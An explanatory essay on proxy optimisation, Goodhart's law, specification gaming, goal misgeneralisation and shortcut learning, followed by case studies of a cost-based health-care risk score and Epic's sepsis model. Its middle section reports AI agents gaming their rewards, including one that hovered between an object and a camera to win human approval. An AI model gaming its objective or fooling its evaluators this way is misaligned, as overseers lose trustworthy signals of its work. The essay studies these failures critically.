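# Proxy optimisation and silent failure in AI systems that do not understand their task

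## What a proxy is, and how it can fail without anyone noticing

Proxy optimisation means improving a measurable quantity, the proxy, in the hope of improving something else that is impossible or hard to measure. Schools do it with test scores and governments with gross domestic product. Machine learning depends on it. A developer picks a number, and a training procedure adjusts a model over many examples until that number is as high (or as low) as it will go. The number is seldom exactly what the model's users want, but it usually tracks what they want closely enough for the model to be useful. Sometimes it stops doing so, and the model can then keep an excellent score while failing at its job.

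A person who wants to be healthier buys a step counter. Her health is the target, the outcome she wants, and her daily step count is the proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. If she gives up swimming, which the counter does not register, in order to walk more, her step count will go up. Her fitness may well go down, even though the summary on her phone shows a record month. This is a silent failure, a failure at the target that the checks in use do not detect. A proxy can also be used to train a model. Suppose the counter's manufacturer wants a model to predict which customers are in good health but has no medical records, so it trains the model to predict each customer's step count instead. The recorded value that a model learns to predict for each example is called the label, and in this case the label is the proxy.

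### Are proxies a mistake?

A developer cannot simply train on the target, because training needs an explicit mathematical function. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that human preferences are vague, vary with context and leave many edge cases unstated. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) likens the developer to someone drafting a contract, who must also turn a goal into rules that another party can carry out, and who loses part of the goal in doing so. Measuring the target can also be too expensive. Blood tests would measure health better than step counts, but testing every owner of a step counter would cost far too much.

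Using a proxy is not an error in itself. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth says that a proxy by definition leaves out part of what people value, but lets them make decisions when the full value is too complicated to measure. Neth asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes, a result he calls proxy failure.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the world as a list of attributes, all of which a person values. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the machine raises its score on that objective as far as the resources allow. They prove that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, while an unmentioned attribute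 is above its minimum, the machine can give up a little of it, spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute and raise its score, so it has not yet reached the maximum.

In one model of a system that recommends online content, the designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The model represents users' limited attention as a cap on the sum of the squares of these four attributes. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. As the system optimises it, total value rises at first, levels off and then drops. Using any other pair of attributes as the objective also eventually leads to a loss.

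Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss has no limit under a condition called compactness. This condition requires that, for any level of true value, the set of states that the resources allow and that reach that level is closed and bounded. Maximising any incomplete proxy then pushes true value below any given level, provided that the lowest possible value of some attribute the proxy omits is low enough.

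Neth thinks this condition misses the point, as a small example shows. Suppose value is the sum of happiness *x* and beauty *y*, both at least zero, and resources require 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best reachable state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends near *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss for someone who began at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a slight gain for someone who began at (2, 2), with a total of 4. The gain is possible, even though compactness holds in both cases, because beauty cannot fall below zero. Neth also objects that compactness rules out every measure of value that has a lower limit, although proxies can obviously fail when value has one.

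He proposes a condition called Actual Balance in its place. It holds when some attribute that the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every reachable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. For example, a university department that rewards the number of papers might gain by accepting slightly less significant ones, but it would not gain from papers with no significance at all, however many it published.

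Actual Balance is the more useful of these conditions because we can apply it to a real case by asking whether the thing left out of the measure does some good now, and whether any gain in the measure could make up for losing it. Sometimes a gain can. If value is *x* + 2*y*, the resources require only *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and the proxy is *y*, then maximising the proxy also maximises value. Even a proxy that fails may be worth keeping if the alternative would use up too much value. In the happiness example, optimising the proxy loses about 2.4 units of value compared with the best reachable state, so measuring the target properly would not be worthwhile if it used up 3 units.

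All of this concerns the long run. The basic model includes no uncertainty, and Neth does not estimate how soon the harm arrives. He accepts that a proxy can be good locally, so that optimising it improves matters for a while. The outcome then depends largely on how hard someone optimises the proxy.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law now refers to the broader observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can cause this.

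In the regressional mechanism, chance contributes to a high score, so a firm that hires the top scorer in an entrance test gets someone able who was probably also lucky that day. In the extremal mechanism, a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails beyond it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so that its readings no longer match the damage. In the causal mechanism, someone intervenes on the measure, or on something connected with it, and breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by altering the marks, without improving what students have learned. In the adversarial mechanism, other people respond to the measure for their own purposes, as in the possibly apocryphal story that a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

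Choosing by score is enough to cause the regressional and extremal effects. A hospital that buys the highest-scoring of ten products has already optimised for the score, even if no vendor cheated and nobody changed the products. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable, because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the highest scorers.

### Selection in numbers

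Suppose that score and target are jointly normal, meaning roughly that both follow the bell curve and a straight line describes the relation between them. Their correlation is 0.7, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average. If we select the top 1% by score, the cut-off is 2.33 and the group's average score is 2.67, which is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by the share selected (0.0267 / 0.01). The group's average on the target is 0.7 × 2.67 = 1.87. The gap of 0.80 between the two averages is the regressional effect, and it grows as the selection becomes stricter.

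| Who is chosen | Average score | Average on the target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by score | 1.75 | 1.23 | 0.53 |
| Top 1% by score | 2.67 | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| Top 0.01% by score | 3.96 | 2.77 | 1.19 |
| Top 1% by score, when one candidate in ten has a trick worth 2 points | 3.77 | 1.30 | 2.47 |

In the first three rows, the proxy overstates the gains from selection but does no harm. Stricter selection still brings in better candidates, though the target rises at only 70% of the rate the score does. The score does become worse at distinguishing between the selected candidates. Within the top 1%, its correlation with the target is only about 0.29.

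In the last row, one candidate in ten, regardless of merit, has a trick that adds two standard deviations to the score and nothing to the target. About 96% of the top 1% are people with the trick. The average score of the top 1% rises from 2.67 to 3.77, while their average on the target falls from 1.87 to 1.30. Anyone who watched only the score would report a great improvement. A check on the whole pool would not raise much alarm either, because the correlation between score and target there falls only from 0.70 to 0.60.

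The mild result in the first three rows also depends on the bell curve. Maier and colleagues summarise recent mathematical work in which the outcome depends on the tails of two distributions, meaning how often the target and the error in the proxy take extreme values. If the target has heavier tails than the error, optimisation stays useful. As the error's tails grow relatively heavier, the correlation between proxy and target among the top scorers falls to zero and can then turn negative, so that further optimisation lowers the target. Mathematicians have proved this for particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along every dimension that the proxy omits. That may be right, but they also say that nobody can write down the true goal and hence nobody can know the tails. Without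 knowing the tails, nobody can establish the harmful case or rule it out.

### A wrong objective, and a right one wrongly learned

In machine learning, behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the outcome its designer intended is called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term this way and describes a collection of around 60 examples. Many come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries out actions and training strengthens whatever earns reward. One team wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The designers of a boat-racing agent added rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks over and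 over.

In both cases the learning algorithm worked, but the objective was wrong. A better algorithm would not fix this, and may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed. Replacing the hand-written reward with a model of human ratings is not enough either, because training can also over-optimise a learned reward.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, it often shared its simulated world with an expert bot that took the correct route, though it earned reward only for its own correct visits. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong route. The agent followed the new bot skilfully around every obstacle, even though it could observe its reward becoming increasingly negative.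 The training feedback was correct, but following the expert had also meant visiting the spheres in the right order, so the feedback was consistent with both goals.

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where a system in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. By contrast, when they turned the same agent's view upside down, it broke down in the ordinary way, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent.

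They found a simpler case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten worked examples of sums such as *x* + *y* − 3, each with two unknowns whose values the model had to request before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked, "What's 6?"

Specification gaming comes from incorrect feedback, and goal misgeneralisation from feedback that is correct but fits more than one goal. Fixing the first means rewriting the objective, while fixing the second means adding training situations in which the competing goals require different behaviour. It can be hard to tell which failure has occurred, because that requires knowing what the feedback rewarded. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had learned to be informative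 on innocent questions and did the same here. Or perhaps its raters, who were told to put helpfulness first, had rewarded replies of that kind. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. They also built many of their examples deliberately, so their collection shows that goal misgeneralisation can happen but gives little idea of how often it does.

The same ambiguity arises in programs that classify things. A cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not part of the task is usually called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests and fail under harder conditions. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star appeared at the top right or bottom left, and every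 moon at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify by position.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that a rule that counted white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training data favoured shape over size or position. Similarly, a classifier can learn to recognise cows in photographs by the grass around them, and may then miss a cow on a beach. More photographs do not necessarily help, because most of the additional cows will also be standing on grass.

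### When a failure stays silent

Many of these failures are easy to notice. Anyone who watches the boat for a minute can see that it is not racing. A failure can go unnoticed only when the people responsible cannot observe the target itself in time.

Developers may miss a failure because their check depends on the same proxy as the system. They usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so both parts contain the same cues and labels. The star-and-moon network passes such a test. A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need would also pass if the testers scored it on cost. Human judges don't prevent this when they see only a stand-in for the outcome. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent that learned to win approval for grasping an object by hovering between the object and the camera.

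A proxy's failure can also go unnoticed because the true outcome arrives late. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a ranking system for online content on which clicks increased and the usual accuracy statistics held steady, while retention and users' trust gradually declined. The problem took several weeks to discover because the slower signals belonged to different teams, who sampled them infrequently. Pandey is an independent researcher writing about unnamed systems, and outsiders cannot check the account. It is a plausible description of how such a delay happens, but it doesn't show how common these delays are.

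In other settings nobody records the true outcome. An employer does not find out how well the applicants it turned away would have done, so if a screening program rejects the wrong people, the employer has no record of those errors.

The most modest remedy for proxy failure is to optimise a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. But as Neth observes, this plan assumes that people can tell whether the target is rising or falling. Some of what matters may be hard to measure, the effects may come late, and a decline that people do notice may have an unrelated cause. Even someone who could catch an error may let it pass because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence contradicts it.

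### What it means to understand a task

A score on familiar data doesn't show whether a system has learned a rule about shapes or a rule about positions. Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing on data that differ systematically from the training data, so that the incidental cue changes but what makes the answer right does not. This suggests a testable sense of "understanding", in which a system understands a task to the extent that it relies on the features that make an answer correct, so its performance holds up when incidental cues change.

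Animal researchers learned long ago to rule out simpler explanations for apparent abilities. Geirhos and colleagues retell an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. Geirhos and colleagues also borrow a rule from comparative psychology that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains the result.

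The definition has weaknesses. Somebody has to decide which features make an answer correct, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging. Relying on context can also be legitimate. People too recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, though they manage much better than the networks when those surroundings are missing. A pass is also provisional, because testers can vary only the cues they have thought of. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning, was meant to exclude shortcuts but contained more of them than anyone had expected. Researchers discovered this only after language models began to do suspiciously well on it.

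The definition concerns what an answer depends on, so a system could meet it or fall short of it whether or not the system experiences anything. Shah and colleagues treat goals in much the same way. When they attribute a goal to a system, they mean that its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally or has any desire to pursue it.

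## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Health systems in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments in the hope of preventing a medical crisis. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who should get a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these products. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

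Ideally, a health system would give the places to the patients who would benefit most. Each patient's benefit is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and try to predict each patient's future need for care.

Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works. In this case they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records, so they could find both the failure and its cause.

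### The programme's two cut-offs

The data came from insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Many appeared in more than one year, so the researchers counted patient-years (one patient in one calendar year). Black patients accounted for 11.9% of these.

The algorithm calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims. Its inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their primary-care doctors some background from the patients' records and asked whether the patients would benefit from the programme.

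### How an accurate prediction understated need

The algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Spending is a natural proxy for need because sick people generally receive more care, but it reflects only the care patients obtain, and Black patients obtained less. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than White patients. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144.

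Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the shortfall. Poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off from work and child care, even with insurance. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and many Black patients have less trust in the health-care system. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or White doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

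As a simplified example, suppose that each chronic condition adds $3,000 to a patient's yearly costs, that nothing else about a patient's health affects cost, and that a Black patient costs $1,800 less than a White patient with the same number of conditions. White patients with 4 conditions then cost as much as Black patients with an average of 4.6. Even a model that predicts cost perfectly would give both groups the same score, although the Black patients have 0.6 more conditions on average ($1,800 / $3,000).

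Leaving race out of the inputs did not help, because the difference was in the label. A model that isn't given race can still learn from past costs and procedures that some patients tend to spend less, and doing so improves its score. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a later guide in which Obermeyer and others write that an algorithm that predicts a biased proxy will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include".

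Spending tracked need differently in the two groups before anyone optimised it, so the failure did not depend on anyone gaming the score or on any of Goodhart's mechanisms.

### Why the usual check passed

A standard test of a risk score is calibration, which is how closely its predictions match later outcomes, overall or within a group. To check for racial bias, an auditor can compare outcomes for Black and White patients with the same score. The algorithm did well on this test when the outcome was cost. If anything, Black patients had slightly higher costs than White patients with the same score. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

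Simpler checks would have been just as reassuring to an administrator worried about under-representation. Black patients had a slightly higher average score than White patients (the 52nd percentile against the 50th), and they made up 17.7% of the patients above the automatic cut-off but only 11.9% of the sample. But Black patients in the sample were also much sicker, averaging 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20 for White patients, so a fair score would have selected still more of them.

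Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use such tools, call this kind of failure label choice bias, a mismatch between the target an algorithm should predict and the biased proxy it does predict. They contrast it with the failure of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. Oximeters measure the right quantity, but less accurately in Black patients. An ordinary accuracy check, broken down by race, can reveal that error but not label choice bias, because the check uses the label as the truth. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, also describe this mechanism as harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias.

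### What exposed the failure

The researchers exposed the failure by comparing the health, rather than the costs, of Black and White patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

A count of conditions is a crude measure of health, so the researchers also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results. Black patients had higher cholesterol than White patients with the same score, and more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier clinical research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that the difference in blood pressure implies 7.6% higher mortality and the difference in HbA1c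 implies 30% higher mortality.

They then simulated how the gap affected access to the programme, repeatedly replacing a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure measures how unfair the ranking was, but hospitals should not expect a new model to reproduce it. The simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which cannot be known in advance.

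Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, because a condition enters the records only when somebody diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that Black patients tend to visit primary-care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related attributes. In its example, a model trained to predict diagnosed diabetes underestimates the risk of having diabetes in every group, but especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If the hospital's records missed more illness among Black patients, the true gap was larger than the one the researchers measured.

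An auditor who checks the score against health instead of cost can also miss the problem if they look only at an overall average. Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the patients' records but released synthetic data with similar statistical properties. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), Modenesi, Chen and colleagues used these data to convert the commercial score into a prediction of each patient's number of chronic conditions. On average, the converted score predicted 1.35 conditions, and the patients had 1.36.

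Modenesi and colleagues then sorted the patients into five groups with similar medical histories. In the sickest group, about a third of the total, the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions on average. In the other four it predicted between 0.19 and 0.72 too many, so the errors cancelled out. Black patients were more likely to be in the sickest group (49% of Black patient-years, against 33% of White), where the score was too low for everyone. Within that group, the score also understated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than it did White patients'. The data are synthetic, so the numbers may differ for the original patients, but they show how an accurate average can hide errors for the patients who matter most to the programme.

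### The case for predicting cost

There were practical reasons to predict cost. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is an efficient summary of a person's health-care needs, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. Health has no single agreed measure. Cost was also the industry standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar models.

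The more serious argument is that the programme exists partly to save money. If so, the patients who will cost the most may be the right ones to enrol, and cost is closer to being the target than a proxy for it. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this is reasonable but reply that the programmes reduce only some kinds of cost. The programmes work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore look for patients with high avoidable costs, which a patient with expensive planned surgery may not have.

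They tested the alternatives by training three new models on two thirds of the data and evaluating them on the remaining third. The models differed only in their label, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. None used race as an input. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the patients in each model's top 3%.

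| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%, while the other columns changed much less. The results also weaken the financial case for using total cost as the label, since it was best only for finding patients with high total costs. The model trained on chronic conditions found patients with almost as much avoidable cost as the model trained on total cost (18.2% against 18.7%), and the model trained on avoidable cost found more than either.

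Predicting cost is appropriate for some purposes. Insurers also use risk scores to estimate the cost of each patient's care and decide how much to pay a medical practice, as the American Academy of Family Physicians explains in *Risk Adjustment in Value-based Payment Models for Primary Care*. The same score could work well for setting payments and still be a poor way to choose patients for extra help.

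### Would a better cost model have helped?

More data or a more powerful algorithm would not have stopped the risk score from missing sick patients while cost remained the label. These changes can make the score predict cost more accurately, but the problem was the difference between cost and need. In the simplified example above, the model already predicted cost perfectly, and the gap was still 0.6 conditions.

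Giving a model that predicts cost more information can make it worse at finding high-need patients. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, used the synthetic data to train two such models. The simpler model had 128 inputs describing current health, and the more complex one added past medical costs and the patient's age, sex and race, for a total of 150. The researchers then counted how many of each model's top-ranked patients were high-need, meaning that they had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The simpler model found more high-need patients at every programme size they tried, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

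They prove a general condition under which this happens. Suppose a developer considers adding an input *Z* to a model that already uses inputs *X*. Among people with the same *X*, *Z* may be positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the target, or the other way round. If the model's prediction is linear in *Z*, adding *Z* then cannot reduce the average squared error on the target, and will generally increase it, even though it improves the prediction of the proxy. Race could be such an input in a cost model. Among patients with the same recorded diagnoses, Black patients cost less, but they may well be sicker if doctors have missed some of their conditions. Using race would then lower their scores when it should raise them.

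Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that the usual advice to include all available data holds when the proxy differs from the target only by random noise unrelated to the inputs. A developer therefore needs some idea of why the proxy and the target differ, and cannot get that from data on the proxy alone.

### How far doctors corrected the score

The manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, responded in a statement that the score was meant to be only one of many pieces of information for selecting patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The statement was reported in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. In the same article, Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it.

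Obermeyer and colleagues had data on whether doctors corrected the algorithm's bias, because the hospital's doctors decided many of the enrolments. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the patients in the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. To see what the score alone would have produced, the researchers kept the actual enrolment rate at each percentile of the score but picked the patients at random, which gave a group that was 18.3% Black. They conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias.

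The difference of 0.9 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The programme's share of the sample is about 1,300 patient-years, so the difference is about 12 of them, and the researchers report a p-value of 0.83. The enrolled patients were also no sicker than those picked at random. They had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% for the random picks.

A larger correction was possible without changing the number of patients enrolled at each score. When the researchers instead picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each percentile, 26.9% of the group was Black, and the group had 6.4% of the conditions.

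The comparison is an imperfect test of doctors' judgement, because enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice the patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. Doctors may also have had good, unrecorded reasons for their choices. The comparison cannot show whether they deferred to the score, since testing that would take an experiment that deliberately gives clinicians wrong advice. But at least at this hospital, the comparison does not support the company's suggestion that doctors' knowledge of their patients would make up for what the score left out.

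### After the study

The researchers did not name the product. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but the complaint was about using predicted cost to decide who needed care.

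The manufacturer had been more receptive in private. When the researchers contacted it after finishing their analysis, it repeated the test on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This partly answers Burghard's objection that the study covered a single hospital, although the dataset could not show how other hospitals used the scores. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) also found the bias in models trained on a nationally representative survey to predict high spending.

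The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the patients, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some improvement was likely, because the new label included health and the test measured health. Still, the experiment showed that the manufacturer could remove most of the measured bias without collecting new data or building a new kind of model. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to include similar improvements in a future version. The published result is experimental and does not show that any hospital received a corrected score.

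There seems to be no public count of how many cost-trained scores remain in use. In 2021 the playbook reported, from work with dozens of organisations, that biased algorithms were in use throughout the health-care system, most commonly because of label choice bias. More recent evidence is indirect. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, describes a survey in which 79% of hospitals that use predictive models reported using them to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care. The survey did not establish what those models predict. Hospitals were less likely to evaluate these models than models for clinical care. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, on the same research, adds that fewer hospitals test their models for bias than for accuracy.

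Some developers still measure progress by cost. In October 2025 Managed Healthcare Executive reported on an AI model for more than 61,000 members of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The model identified 41% of the patients who would be in the top 5% by future spending, compared with 29% for a conventional model. It predicted cost better, and it may have helped to find sick patients too. But we cannot tell from the cost figures whether it did, or whether it missed sick patients who spent little.

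Other developers have moved to different outcomes. One of Maryland's state risk models predicts an outcome based on the federal Prevention Quality Indicators, which count hospital admissions that good outpatient care can often prevent (Hilltop, 2026). This outcome is close to the avoidable costs that Obermeyer and colleagues proposed as a label.

Researchers have also looked for ways to compare labels before building a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which its developers tried on 1,024 patient records from this case, about 3% of the available data. They report that it could identify which of three labels (total costs, avoidable costs or chronic conditions) would lead to the least bias. Somebody still has to propose the alternative labels and record them. As Modenesi and colleagues note, an audit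 against a recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome, and their own audit of this algorithm was possible only because the data included a measure of health alongside cost.

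## A sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of cases in an independent test

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague. A clinician quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) says it can be really hard to know which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

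An automatic alarm could help, but only if it sounds before staff would have acted anyway. The target is therefore limited to patients who are developing sepsis that nobody has recognised yet.

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that serves more than half of US patients. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside that software and scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts from the patient's record and converts the total into a risk. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using it.

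Hospitals had reasons to adopt Epic's sepsis model besides its accuracy. It came with software they already owned, and federal quality measures penalise hospitals that are slow to start antibiotics, as Dinerstein points out in *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare*. An investigation by the news site STAT, cited in the AI Incident Database, found that Epic had paid hospitals up to $1 million to use its algorithms. Most of the evidence that the model worked came from Epic's internal documents or from health systems that reported results alongside the company. The model lacked external validation, which means testing on data from places or people that played no part in building it.

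### The Michigan test

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019, and 2,552 of these involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

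The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6. At that threshold, the model flagged 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and raised no alert for 83% of the patients without sepsis (its specificity).

Out of every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 66 involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of these and missed 44. It also raised about 159 false alarms, so only 22 of its 181 alerts, or 12%, were correct. Its specificity was 83%, meaning it wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis. Because these patients outnumbered those with sepsis by 14 to 1, even that small share produced far more false alarms than correct alerts.

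Many of the correct alerts were also unnecessary. Clinicians had already given most of the flagged sepsis patients antibiotics in time, which the researchers defined as no later than three hours after the onset of sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time, about 5 per 1,000 hospitalisations. Staff would have had to respond to alerts on 38 hospitalisations to find one such patient (6,971 / 183).

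A hospital could easily overlook this failure in daily use. Staff notice false alarms, but a missing alarm gives them nothing to investigate, and clinicians recognise sepsis in many of the missed patients without the model's help. To find out how many cases the model missed, the hospital has to compare all the scores with all the sepsis cases, and the result depends on how it defines a case.

### Who has sepsis, and when does it begin?

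Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap between the two sets of results to two choices Epic made when developing the model. The first was to use billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are an unreliable record of who was ill. MedCity News (2021) quotes the criticism that the model in effect learned to identify "which patients will be billed for sepsis". Like the cost label in the previous case, this label was an administrative record used in place of a medical fact.

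Second, Epic defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which patients clinicians would recognise as having sepsis, and when. Patients whose sepsis nobody noticed were not counted as cases in the training data, although an alarm would be most useful for them.

The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which look for signs such as failing organs. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. That is fair to Epic, but its definition was based on billing, which makes it less useful because a hospital doesn't need software to predict its own bills.

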